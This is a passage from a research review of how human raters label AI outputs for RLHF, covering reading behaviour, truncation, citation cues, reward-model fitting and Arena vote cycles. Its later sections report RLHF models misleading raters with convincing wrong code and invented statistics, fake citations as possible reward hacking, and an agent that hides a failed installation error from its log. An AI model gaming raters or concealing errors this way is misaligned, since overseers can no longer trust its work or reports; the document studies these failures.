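| Showing the score for each clip | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training in the same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing participants the numbers had large effects in both directions, even though nobody told them to use the numbers. About a quarter of choices still went against the displayed score. People in the regret group saw the best possible score from the start of each clip, the best score still possible after the van's moves, and the difference between the two. These numbers supplied the information about the future that the clip left out. Developers usually cannot show such numbers, because calculating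 them requires the rewards that the labels are being collected to discover.

Training is more practical. Participants learned to calculate one of the scores, practised with feedback and then judged 50 pairs of clips. However, the researchers also changed the question, asking people trained on partial return which path had the highest "score so far" and the control group which path they preferred. The improvement therefore reflects both how well people could do the calculation and any change in how they expressed a preference.

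Labels can fit an assumption better and still be less useful. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they were taught, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained on partial return averaged 4.2, while those trained on regret averaged 6.3. Training on partial return therefore made people follow a rule they often disagreed with. Rewards learned from their labels also led to worse driving than rewards learned from the control group's labels. The researchers attribute this to the ambiguity that partial return leaves about the rewards.

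Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" raised agreement with partial return by about 10 percentage points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making did not raise agreement with regret, already about 70% in the control group. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the van to a random place, neither of two new questions had a significant effect in the intended direction, and one shifted choices towards a different rule.

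The samples were small except in the tests of displayed numbers. Each group of nine or ten people produced several hundred labels, so a few unusual participants could have affected the results. The researchers also excluded people who misunderstood the game or did not pay attention, which removed 19 of 49 from the first training experiment and 33 of 60 from the first experiment on wording. The results may not apply to less carefully selected raters.

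Training is most useful if people can apply it to material the developer has not scored. To test whether training carries over, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people in the delivery game and then had them judge clips from a space game with different rewards. Agreement was 86.3% among people trained on partial return, compared with 60.0% in the control group. Training on regret did not carry over, as agreement was about 73% with or without it.

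One possible reason is that the control group already followed regret fairly often, which left less room for improvement. Fatigue may also have contributed. People trained on regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained on partial return, and rated their ability to calculate the score at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0 for the partial return group. But they agreed with their rule more often (an average of 6.6 compared with 4.8), so they probably had trouble applying the rule rather than accepting it.

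## What raters of AI outputs read, miss and approve

In the delivery-game experiments, researchers decided where each clip ended, whereas people who rate chatbot answers can usually see the whole text and choose how much of it to read. Studies of what these raters read, what they approve and which cues they respond to show what they can miss.

### How much raters read

For the blurred-text study described earlier, de Langis and colleagues recruited 300 native English speakers online and paid each $3 to judge ten pairs of chatbot answers. The researchers counted a word as read if the rater's mouse uncovered it for at least 0.16 seconds. The answers were short, averaging about 136 words, partly because the researchers left out the longest tenth of the items in the dataset.

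By this measure, raters read 55% of the words in the answers and 59% of those in the prompts. A rater who read everything would still score below 100%, because people pass quickly over words such as "a" and "the". Raters skipped an average of 21.7 words in the answer they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose. (The definition of skipping must be stricter here than for the 55% figure, since 45% of 136 words is about 61.) The skipped words clustered near the ends of answers, especially rejected ones.

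De Langis and colleagues suggest that raters often recognise the worse answer early and stop reading it. This saves time when an answer is consistent in quality, but the rater misses any correct solution that follows a clumsy opening. The recordings also can't show whether raters judged an answer to be worse before they stopped reading it. Some may have lost interest because of its style, read less of it and rejected it as a result.

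Raters re-read something in 54% of trials. They returned to the answer they chose in 38% of trials and to the one they rejected in 25%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen answer last, apparently to confirm the choice. This check can catch a fault in the chosen answer, but raters will still miss any merit in the end of the rejected answer if they left it unread.

A rater may read a strange passage closely and still prefer the answer that contains it. In one example, a user asked for flavourings to mix into beef patties. The rater lingered on one answer's claim that mayonnaise is used as a weapon, then chose that answer over one that suggested teriyaki or Cajun seasoning.

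The interface may have changed how people read. In a pilot study, 20 of 68 participants commented on the mouse tracking, of whom eight liked it and seven complained that it slowed them down. This slowdown could have made people skip more than they would on an ordinary screen, so the direction of the pattern is more reliable than its size.

### Why agreement does not show that partial reading is safe

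Raters agreed little with one another (the alpha of 0.25 reported earlier) and matched the dataset's original label only 59% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They showed no preference for the first or second position.

Raters who agreed with each other were more likely to have re-read parts of the text, while raters who went back and forth between the two answers were more likely to disagree. Pairs of raters who disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315 for pairs who agreed. Re-reading may improve judgments, and people may go back and forth because the two answers are hard to compare. The study didn't randomly assign raters to re-read, so it can't separate these explanations.

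How much raters read made no detectable difference to agreement. Raters who agreed had read 58% of the words on average, and those who disagreed had read 57%. De Langis and colleagues take this to mean that skimming does not necessarily harm label quality, but add that it could make raters overlook relevant information.

Agreement between raters is a poor test of whether they read the whole output, because raters who miss the same thing also agree. Suppose answer A is better written than answer B but ends with a dangerous error. Raters who reach the error choose B, and those who stop before it choose A. The table shows what happens if each rater reaches the error independently of the others.

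| Raters who reach the error | Raters who choose the better answer, B | Chance that two raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 82% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |

Two raters are as likely to agree when 10% of raters find the error as when 90% do. If reading more raises the share who find it from 10% to 50%, the labels become much more accurate but agreement falls. If the share rises further to 90%, accuracy and agreement both improve. Across many comparisons, these rises and falls in agreement can average out to almost no change, even if reading further has a large effect on the labels.

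The measure of reading was also coarse. It counted how many words people read, but two raters who each read 58% may have read different parts. The words that raters concentrated on overlapped slightly more when they agreed than when they disagreed (16% compared with 13%), but the difference did not meet the study's threshold for significance. A stronger test would compare the labels with those of people who had read both answers to the end and checked them. De Langis and colleagues suggest the simpler precaution of asking raters comprehension questions about the later parts of both answers.

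### Answers that stop mid-sentence

Sometimes raters can't read the end of an answer because the software has cut it off. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, examined 900 answers that three small language models gave to factual questions. Of these, 258 (28.7%) reached a length limit and stopped mid-text. One person and seven AI judges each labelled every answer for hallucinations, meaning false or invented claims.

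The three AI judges that agreed best with this person disagreed with them more often on truncated answers than on the shortest answers, mostly because truncated answers are long. The judges disagreed on 20–23% of truncated answers, compared with 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens (word pieces) or more and 4–5% of the shortest answers (up to 32 tokens). Truncation itself therefore accounts for at most a few percentage points of the gap.

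People seem to have had less trouble with truncated answers than the AI judges did. A second person labelled 300 of the answers, and agreement between the two people was 0.83 on complete answers and 0.75 on truncated ones, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For the three best AI judges, agreement with the first person fell from about 0.8 to between 0.53 and 0.58. The 0.75 figure is uncertain because it is based on only 87 truncated answers. The type of question may also matter, because three-quarters of the truncated answers came from one set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions from models.

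None of these figures shows how often the missing text would have changed a label, because both people and AI judges saw only the cut-off versions. But under the labelling rule, truncation will usually make the model look more truthful than it is. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained at least one false specific claim or contradicted the reference answer. Restoring the missing end can add a false claim but can't remove one. Suppose a full answer makes four claims, each with an independent 10% chance of being false. Then 34% of full answers contain a false claim, but only 27% do if the fourth claim is cut off.

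The AI judges also had limited information, but this pushed their labels in the opposite direction. They compared each answer with a reference answer that could be as short as one word. Under one set of instructions, they had to flag any claim the reference didn't support, so a correct answer with an extra true detail counted as a hallucination. Under another set, they had to flag only claims that were false or contradicted the reference.

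Hit and false alarm rates are available for one of these judges, GPT-5-mini, so its sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) can be calculated. Here a "yes" means the judge flagged a hallucination.

| Instruction | Hallucinated answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag anything the reference does not support | 97% | 53% | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| Flag only what is false or contradicted | 85% | 11% | 2.3 | 0.1 |

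The second instruction raised the judge's sensitivity somewhat, but it mainly shifted the criterion, from a strong bias toward flagging claims to nearly neutral. Valjakka and colleagues also tested longer and shorter wordings of both instructions and found that the rule for missing support mattered much more than the amount of detail in the prompt. Human raters may likewise label the same output quite differently depending on what they are told to do when information is missing, although this test used only an AI judge.

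### What people approve when time is short

The 2024 study by Wen and colleagues included the programming experiment described earlier and another in which people judged answers to questions about long stories. The 35 raters in the story experiment were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students hired online. The researchers had dropped ten other recruits, mainly for being inaccurate or for accepting the model's argument whatever it was. Each rater saw a story, a question about it, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, so most people could have read perhaps a fifth of one in that time.

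The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways. One used a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The other used a task-specific reward model based on people's judgments of arguments about these kinds of stories. After RLHF, raters approved outputs more often in both question-answering cases and in programming, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. On question answering, raters' false positive rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the task-specific reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general one.

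Separating lost sensitivity from leniency also requires hit rates. Wen and colleagues don't give these in figures, but the changes in approval and error rates allow an estimate. When a rater approves one more correct output, approval goes up and the error rate goes down. When a rater approves one more wrong output, both go up. If a share p of outputs is correct both before and after training, then

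change in hit rate = (change in approval − change in error rate) / 2p

change in false alarm rate = (change in approval + change in error rate) / 2(1 − p)

About half of the story answers and 35% of the programs were correct. The table gives changes in percentage points, and its last two columns are estimates from these formulas.

| Task | Approval | Raters' error rate | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
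|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | +2 | +17 |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | −10 | +22 |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 0 | +22 |

Raters lost sensitivity in all three settings. The estimated hit rate barely changed in two and fell in the third, whereas leniency alone would have raised it as well as the false-alarm rate. The result for programs is close to the earlier example, where d′ fell from 1.06 to 0.58. The estimated rises in false alarms differ somewhat from the measured ones (+23.5, +24.1 and +18.3 points, in the order of the table) because the researchers measured false positives only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

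Raters did especially poorly with the task-specific reward model, where their error rate of 58.5% was worse than chance. Since half the answers were correct, they approved wrong answers more often than right ones. Combining the error rates with the measured false positive rates gives a d′ that falls from about 0.4 to about −0.4.

The criterion (c) also became more lenient in all three settings, though the raters may not have relaxed their standards. The criterion is measured from the midpoint between the average impressions of right and wrong outputs, so a rater who keeps the same standard will appear more lenient if wrong outputs become more convincing. Raters' effort didn't decline either. They used the full three minutes on stories before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on programs afterwards (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

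The raters' usual checks worked less well on the trained model's outputs. Wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's. But the trained model's tangled code passed every test the rater wrote, while the original model's program was divided into clear parts that made its error easy to find. In the story task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence. One rater accepted a wrong answer backed by made-up figures and commented that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

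### What remains of these results

The strongest challenge concerns how the models came to produce such outputs. Besides the flaws described earlier, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report in ICLR Blogposts that the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. When they reran the training with the general reward model, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

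The critics then gave the full stories to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer language model, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little. However, its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, so the newer model or the reasoning step must explain part of the difference. The critics tested only this setting.

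The critique also appeared on the forum LessWrong, as *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, with a reply from the original researchers. They argue that many developers have to shorten texts during training, and say they deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. But the raters in their study had three minutes and could look up a quotation in the story, while the reward model could not, so the raters and the model are likely to miss different things.

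As with the programming results, the critique casts more doubt on whether ordinary RLHF produces misleading outputs than on whether raters with little time approve them. The models are also old and small, with about 7 billion parameters each. Current models make fewer mistakes on such tasks, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to find, so approval rates for current models could be higher or lower than those measured in 2024.

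### Citations and other visible cues

Raters who can't check an answer can still notice whether it looks well supported. The invented statistics in the story task made answers look well supported, and citations can do the same, because a rater can see that an answer cites a paper without knowing what the paper found.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyses two collections of human choices between cited answers to scientific questions. SciArena has 12,249 usable comparisons by 102 researchers, and ResearchQA has 169 by PhD holders and students. The paper uses an extended Bradley–Terry model to estimate how each feature of an answer relates to its chance of being chosen, holding the other features constant.

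Citation count and citation diversity are separate features in this analysis. Diversity is highest when an answer spreads its citations evenly over many sources. An answer that cites one paper four times has a diversity of 0, while one that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2. The table shows how an answer's chance of winning changes, in percentage points, when its lead over the other answer on a feature grows by one standard deviation.

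| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| More diverse citations | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| More citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Citations that do not match the reference list | not tested | −10.1 |
| Longer answer | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |
| More content missing from the other answer | +4.2 | not significant |

In SciArena, citations had small effects on which answer human raters preferred. An answer that would otherwise win half the time would win 51.8% of the time with more diverse citations. Raters didn't simply reward the answer with more citations. With diversity held constant, extra citations mostly repeat sources the answer already cites, and raters may have seen them as clutter.

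The larger effects in ResearchQA come from far fewer comparisons, all between answers from the same two AI models. If one model usually wrote longer answers and was also better in some other way, raters' preference for that model could look like a preference for length. The difference between the collections is a reason not to correct all labels for a standard "length bias".

Both groups of raters could open the cited sources, but their votes alone don't show whether they did. They could have noticed a mismatch between the text and the reference list without opening anything. The preference for diverse citations is harder to interpret, because diverse sources may make an answer look thorough, or the answers may have been more thorough in ways the analysis didn't measure.

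Four AI judges, which could not open the sources, responded differently from human raters. In SciArena, all four favoured diverse citations more strongly than people did, by 5.2 to 7.5 points. One, a model trained specifically to judge outputs, penalised answers with more citations by 12.8 points. In ResearchQA, three of the four favoured longer answers, by 5.9 to 11.2 points. An AI judge can therefore have different biases from the human raters it replaces.

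Hou and colleagues also altered the reference lists in ResearchQA without changing the text of the answers. When they shuffled the words in titles or changed the publication years, the AI judges chose the altered answer less often, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Attaching links to the wrong titles can stop a reader from finding the source, but it reduced the judges' preference by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for only two of the four judges. The judges also penalised incorrect past years more than impossible future ones.

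*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested open language models at several stages of training on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% before the later stages of training, which include learning from preferences, to 56.7% after them. A simple preference model that was given only surface features of the citations, and no information about whether the sources existed, favoured the outputs of the later stages 86% of the time. By holding the number of citations constant, Naboulsi showed that the model was rewarding a higher number of citations.

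This shows that a judge who counted sources without checking them would favour the models that invented more of them. It doesn't show that human raters count sources this way, and the researchers in SciArena slightly preferred fewer citations. Naboulsi also concludes that preference training is only a possible cause of the fake citations, since models that have learned to follow instructions may invent sources simply because users ask for them.

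### Showing different versions of the same output

The clearest way to measure the effect of an information limit is to randomly assign raters to a complete or degraded version of the same pair of outputs and compare their labels. None of these studies of text did this with human raters. De Langis and colleagues let people choose how much to read, Wen and colleagues gave everyone the same time limit, and Hou and colleagues analysed choices people had already made. Orghian and Hidalgo's face experiments, described earlier, showed different groups different versions of the same picture, but participants rated single photographs rather than choosing between AI outputs.

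Two of the studies altered outputs and examined how AI judges responded. Hou and colleagues tested reference lists. Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra details from answers and had an AI judge label them again under the stricter instruction. The share of correct answers that it wrongly flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. The core of each answer stayed the same, so the extra details must have caused many of the errors. Such tests are cheap, but AI judges differ too much from people for the results to replace human ones.

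If 60% of raters choose A when they see both answers in full and 55% choose it when the last paragraphs are missing, an experiment with people would need about 1,500 independent labels for each version to detect the difference reliably. The pairs would also have to include mistakes in the hidden parts of both the stronger and the weaker answers. Otherwise, shifts in opposite directions could cancel out, and the average would show no effect from the missing paragraphs.

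## How uneven scrutiny distorts a reward model

Developers usually fit a reward model without knowing how closely raters examined each pair. Raters may see most of the difference between two short answers and very little of the difference between two long programs. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, works out what a reward model learns when scrutiny varies in this way. The analysis assumes that labels follow the formula

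log odds of choosing A over B = η + βΔ

The true quality difference Δ is A's score minus B's if raters saw and checked everything relevant. The attention multiplier β scales that difference before it shows in a label. The default tendency η covers whatever pushes raters towards A regardless of quality, such as its position or a familiar format. If β is 1 and η is 0, the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

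Xing motivates the formula with rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather information only as long as it is worth the effort, but does not strictly derive it from the theory. In the theory's standard version, β equals 1 divided by the cost of information, so it halves when checking takes twice as much effort. The formula works poorly for errors that raters either find or miss, because it predicts that labels change steadily as an error becomes more serious.

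People differ widely in β, at least in a simple visual task. Xing re-analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true differences were known. One step of difference raised the log odds of a correct choice by 0.45 for one participant and 2.70 for another. Gaze behaved somewhat like η. For the same true difference, looking at one bar a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, though people may also look longer at a bar they are already inclined to choose.

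### Close pairs and hidden differences

A split near 50–50 can mean that two outputs are about equally good, or that one is much better and raters can't easily tell. Suppose two correct programs differ only slightly in style, so Δ is 0.2, and raters see the difference clearly, so β is 1. In another pair, one program has a serious error, so Δ is 2, but raters rarely notice it, so β is 0.1. If raters have no default tendency, the log odds are 0.2 in both pairs, and 55% of raters choose the better program.

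A full review would leave the first split at 55% and raise the second to 88%. The reward model can't capture this difference because it receives the same labels for both pairs and learns the same small score gap. Xing argues that near-even splits deserve the most suspicion when safety is at stake, because subtle faults often take effort to find.

Even a weak default can reverse the label when β is low. If the program with the error has tidier code, the correct program might have an η of −0.5. The log odds of choosing the correct program are then −0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = −0.3, so only 43% of raters choose it. With the same η and a β of 1, 82% would choose it.

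### When a single set of scores can fit the labels

Low rater attention does little damage to a ranking if it is equally low across all comparisons. Suppose three outputs have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and β is 0.5 for every pair. Scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 then fit the labels exactly. The gaps between scores are half their true size, but the order is right.

Uneven attention can produce labels that no set of scores fits. To detect this, a developer can follow the log odds around a loop. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are differences between scores, so they cancel:

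[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0

Xing shows the converse, that if the log odds sum to zero around every loop of compared outputs, some set of scores reproduces them exactly. In the example with equal attention, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. If β falls to 0.1 for the pair A and C only, the sum becomes 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8, and no set of scores can fit all three pairs.

The choices between portable computers with missing specifications fail this test by a wide margin. Majorities of 62% (A over B), 64% (B over C) and 79% (C over A) correspond to log odds of 0.49, 0.58 and 1.32, which sum to about 2.4. Kivetz and Simonson had about 60 people judge each pair, and with samples of that size, chance would typically shift the sum by only about 0.5. A Bradley–Terry fit with equal numbers of labels for each pair would rank C first, B second and A last, contradicting the majority in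 two of the three pairs.

Uneven attention alone cannot explain this circle. As long as β is positive and η is zero, the majority in every pair favours the better option, so majority choices can't form a circle. The formula can reproduce the computer choices only if the default changes from pair to pair, for example by favouring whichever computer is better on the specification that both list. Pooling people with different tastes could also produce a circle, although some participants made circular choices on their own.

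Wrong labels can also pass the test. If raters always favor a confident tone by the same amount, that amount becomes part of each confident output's score, and the loops still sum to zero. The reward model then fits the labels perfectly but ranks some worse answers too high because they sound confident.

### How correct majorities can produce a wrong ranking

Xing gives an example in which most raters choose the better output in every pair, yet the fitted scores put the wrong output first. Suppose three programs, A, B and C, have true values of 2, 1 and 0. A's code is dense, so raters struggle to compare it with either of the others. B and C have the same clear layout, so their differences stand out. The example assumes no default tendencies. The last column of the table shows the fitted Bradley–Terry model's predictions.

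| Pair | True difference | β | Log odds | Raters who choose the better program | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

If each pair has the same number of labels, fitting stops when every program's predicted wins match its actual wins. For moderate log odds, the share of raters who choose a program is roughly 1/2 plus a quarter of the log odds, so the log odds can stand in for wins. With C's score set to zero, the conditions for A and B are

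[r(A) − r(B)] + r(A) = 0.4 + 0.4, so 2r(A) − r(B) = 0.8

[r(B) − r(A)] + r(B) = −0.4 + 2.0, so 2r(B) − r(A) = 1.6

The solution is r(A) = 1.07 and r(B) = 1.33. Without the approximation, the scores are 0.98 and 1.11. B scores higher in both cases, although A is better and 60% of raters prefer it to B.

B ranks above A because it has the better overall record. A wins 60% of its comparisons, while B wins 40% against A and 88% against C, an average of 64%. The Bradley-Terry model ranks items by their win records when every pair has been compared equally often, which *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes as a familiar result. B's record is better because raters can easily see its advantage over C but can barely see A's.

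*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) had already reported the same reversal in games. Elo ratings, which rank chess players, use the same formula as Bradley–Terry. If player A beats both B and C slightly more often than not, B can still be rated above A by beating C much more often. When each pair plays equally often and A beats both opponents with probability p, B comes first if it beats C with probability above 3p − 1. That threshold is 80% when p is 60%, and the reversal can't happen when p is above two-thirds.

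The result also depends on how often the developer compares each pair. With the same raters and programs, A leads by about 0.09 if half the labels compare A with B and a quarter go to each of the other two pairs.

A developer could avoid the error in this small example by checking the three majorities, but many real datasets have only one label per pair and so have no majorities to check. Xing proves the result for a fixed set of outputs to one prompt and leaves reward models that generalise across prompts to future work. The example shows that a reversal can happen, but nobody has measured how often it does in real training data.

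### Why more labels do not solve the problem

Collecting more labels for the three programs would only measure the 60%, 60% and 88% more precisely, so the fitted scores would rank the programs in the wrong order more consistently.

A more flexible model can't recover the true values either, because the labels depend only on the total η + βΔ. The table lists four explanations for a pair in which 60% of raters choose A, or log odds of 0.4.

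| Explanation | Δ | β | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better, and raters see this clearly | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| A is much better, but the difference is mostly hidden | 4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The outputs are equally good, and raters like A's format | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| A is worse, but raters strongly favour its format | −1 | 1 | 1.4 |

Statisticians call this non-identification. Different values of the unknowns predict exactly the same data, so no amount of data can reveal which values are correct. Xing proves that the problem extends to any set of outputs. For any true values and attention multipliers a developer picks, some set of default tendencies will reproduce the labels perfectly. If the developer assumes there are no defaults, the majority preference in each pair shows which output is better, but not by how much. For the three programs, true values of 2, 1 and 0 can then produce the same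 labels as true values of 100, 1 and 0.

Pairwise labels can also hide correlations between raters' impressions of different outputs. When all the options are equally good on average, every pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations are. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies the version of Thurstone's model with correlated impressions and proves that asking people to choose the best of three options makes it possible to recover the correlations. This would help a developer learn which outputs appeal to the same people, but it would not expose an error that raters miss in all three outputs.

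Even when β is known and η is zero, low attention makes labels far less informative. If the true difference between two outputs rises from 0 to 1, the share of raters who choose the better one rises by 23 percentage points when β is 1 but only 2.5 points when β is 0.1. Random error in that share shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a shift one-tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many labels, and the information in each label falls in proportion to β².

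Xing turns this into a minimum number of labels. To identify the better of two outputs with an error rate of at most α, a developer needs at least

n = 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²Δ²)

With an error rate of 5% and a true difference of 1, the minimum is 4 labels when β is 1, 324 when it is 0.1 and 32,400 when it is 0.01. A simple majority vote needs more, about 1,100 labels when β is 0.1. If β is zero, each label is equally likely to favor either output, so no number of labels is enough.

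Uneven scrutiny can undermine a common way of saving money on labels, asking raters only about pairs where the reward model is least certain. In the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, the developer learns most about the score gap from a label when the two outputs are evenly matched. But if raters split evenly because they can't see the difference, the developer learns almost nothing from each label, and would be spending the most on pairs for which ordinary labels are least useful. Giving raters more time or better tools for those pairs could raise β, the sensitivity of their choices to the score gap, but choosing pairs more cleverly does not.

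### Testing votes from Chatbot Arena

To look for such inconsistencies in real votes, Xing analysed a public dataset of 57,477 comparisons between 64 language models on Chatbot Arena. Xing excluded ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and then pairs of models with fewer than 100 remaining votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

The analysis splits the log odds into a part that a single set of scores can explain and a cyclic part that it can't. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) developed this method for comparison data and warns that the cyclic part may be a real feature of the data, not just noise. The cyclic share is the cyclic part's sum of squares divided by the total sum of squares, with more weight on pairs that have more votes. The share is 31% in the three-program example and 82% for the portable computers.

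In the Arena votes, the cyclic share was 4.2%. Some of this comes from the limited number of votes, so Xing simulated 2,000 datasets of the same size in which the Bradley–Terry model was exactly right. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% and was below 3.5% in 95% of these datasets. A share of 4.2% or higher would arise by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.008), so a single score per model cannot fully explain the Arena votes.

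The misfit is small, however. The best set of scores lost about 0.0034 bits of information per vote, or roughly 0.0013 after a correction for noise, out of a possible one bit. No single loop of three models stood out, so the evidence comes from the whole set of pairs. The result held when the analysis required 50 or 200 votes per pair instead of 100. It weakened to p = 0.06 when ties counted as half a win for each model, and it was no longer significant when the analysis included pairs with few votes.

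### Other causes of inconsistent votes

Pooling people with different tastes can produce the same inconsistent votes as limited attention, and the Arena data pool many users and many prompts. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) shows how this can happen. In an experiment on snacks, 84% of choices favoured KitKat over M&M's, 58% favoured M&M's over fruit snacks, and 61% favoured KitKat over fruit snacks. The log odds around this loop sum to about 1.5, which might suggest that KitKat and fruit snacks are hard to compare.

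But people who are never unsure of their preferences could produce the same figures. If 58% rank KitKat first, M&M's second and fruit snacks last, 3% rank KitKat first and M&M's last, and the other 39% rank fruit snacks first, the three percentages match as long as most of the last group prefer KitKat to M&M's. Si re-analysed this experiment and another on judging whether images look alike, and found that differences between people explained the inconsistencies well in both.

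The labels for the three programs would also look identical if 48% of raters ranked them A, B, C, 12% ranked them A, C, B, and 40% ranked them B, C, A. In that case nothing is hidden, and B's first place is a defensible compromise between people who disagree about A. Whether the fitted ranking is a mistake therefore depends on why raters split, which the labels don't show. Some patterns, however, can't come from differences in taste alone. If 90% choose A over B and 90% choose B over C but only 60% choose A over C, no mixture of people who find all three comparisons equally easy can produce those figures.

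*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and estimated a separate multiplier for each kind of pair, relative to pairs of unrelated models. The multiplier was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their direct comparisons, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. A simple account of attention would predict low multipliers for near-copies, because they might be hard to tell apart.

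Similar answers may be easier to compare because they differ in fewer ways. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) proposes that a comparison becomes easier as the overall difference in value grows relative to the sum of the differences on individual features. Under this theory, two answers that are alike except for one mistake are easy to compare, while a concise answer and a detailed one are harder because the rater must weigh several advantages against each other. Bakshi and colleagues found that similarity in wording or formatting predicted the multipliers better than similarity in meaning did, but they could not establish the cause. When they allowed each model's score to vary across 20 topics, the multipliers stayed above 1, but topics this broad can't account for every difference between prompts.

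These uneven multipliers hardly affected the overall ranking, partly because about 89% of the votes compared unrelated models. Correcting for them moved models by an average of 2.2 points on the Arena's Elo scale and by 8 at most, and no two related models swapped places. However, the uncorrected scores made the odds between related models about 9% too close to even.

Bakshi and colleagues point out that it is unclear how far this applies to reward models. The Arena gives each model one score across all prompts, whereas a reward model scores each answer to a particular prompt. But training data for reward models often include pairs of answers from the same model, and these pairs are among the most similar a rater will see. In an older dataset of human choices between summaries, same-model pairs had a multiplier of 1.17, but the effect did not hold up in the training portion alone.

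## Training a model on what looks good to the rater

In the last step of RLHF, developers train the policy to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, so the reward model's errors can do more damage than if it only ranked existing outputs. When raters see only part of what happened, a policy can score higher either by doing better work or by making its work look better. Lang and colleagues analyse this problem mathematically for AI agents whose raters see only a log of what the agents did.

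### The observation return

In their main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. Installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns 10. A failed CUDA installation loses 5 points, and hiding the error message loses another r points because the user dislikes hidden errors. Suppose r is 1.

The total for a run is its true return, G. If the agent installs the drivers and stops, the true return is 1. If it instead goes on to try to install CUDA, fails and hides the error, the true return is 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. Both runs leave the same log, which mentions the drivers but not CUDA.

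The rater therefore has to guess what happened. Lang and colleagues describe this guess with a belief model, which gives the probability that the rater assigns to each run that could have produced the log. A rater who thinks the two runs are equally likely expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2 points. This expected value is the observation return of both runs:

G_obs(run) = Σ P(possible run | log) × G(possible run)

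P is the rater's belief, which may be wrong. Lang and colleagues assume that raters choose between logs according to the Bradley–Terry model, with observation returns as the scores:

log odds of preferring run 1 to run 2 = G_obs(run 1) − G_obs(run 2)

Ordinary RLHF fits scores to these choices as if the rater had seen everything. With unlimited labels, the fitted scores equal the observation returns plus a constant that does not affect which policy scores highest. Training therefore maximises the average observation return, J_obs, instead of the average true return, J. Direct preference optimization has the same problem. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about ordinary RLHF and studies what a developer could learn by modelling the rater's belief.

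### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A rater can judge a run too favourably or too harshly. Lang and colleagues measure the two errors separately:

overestimation error: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation error: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

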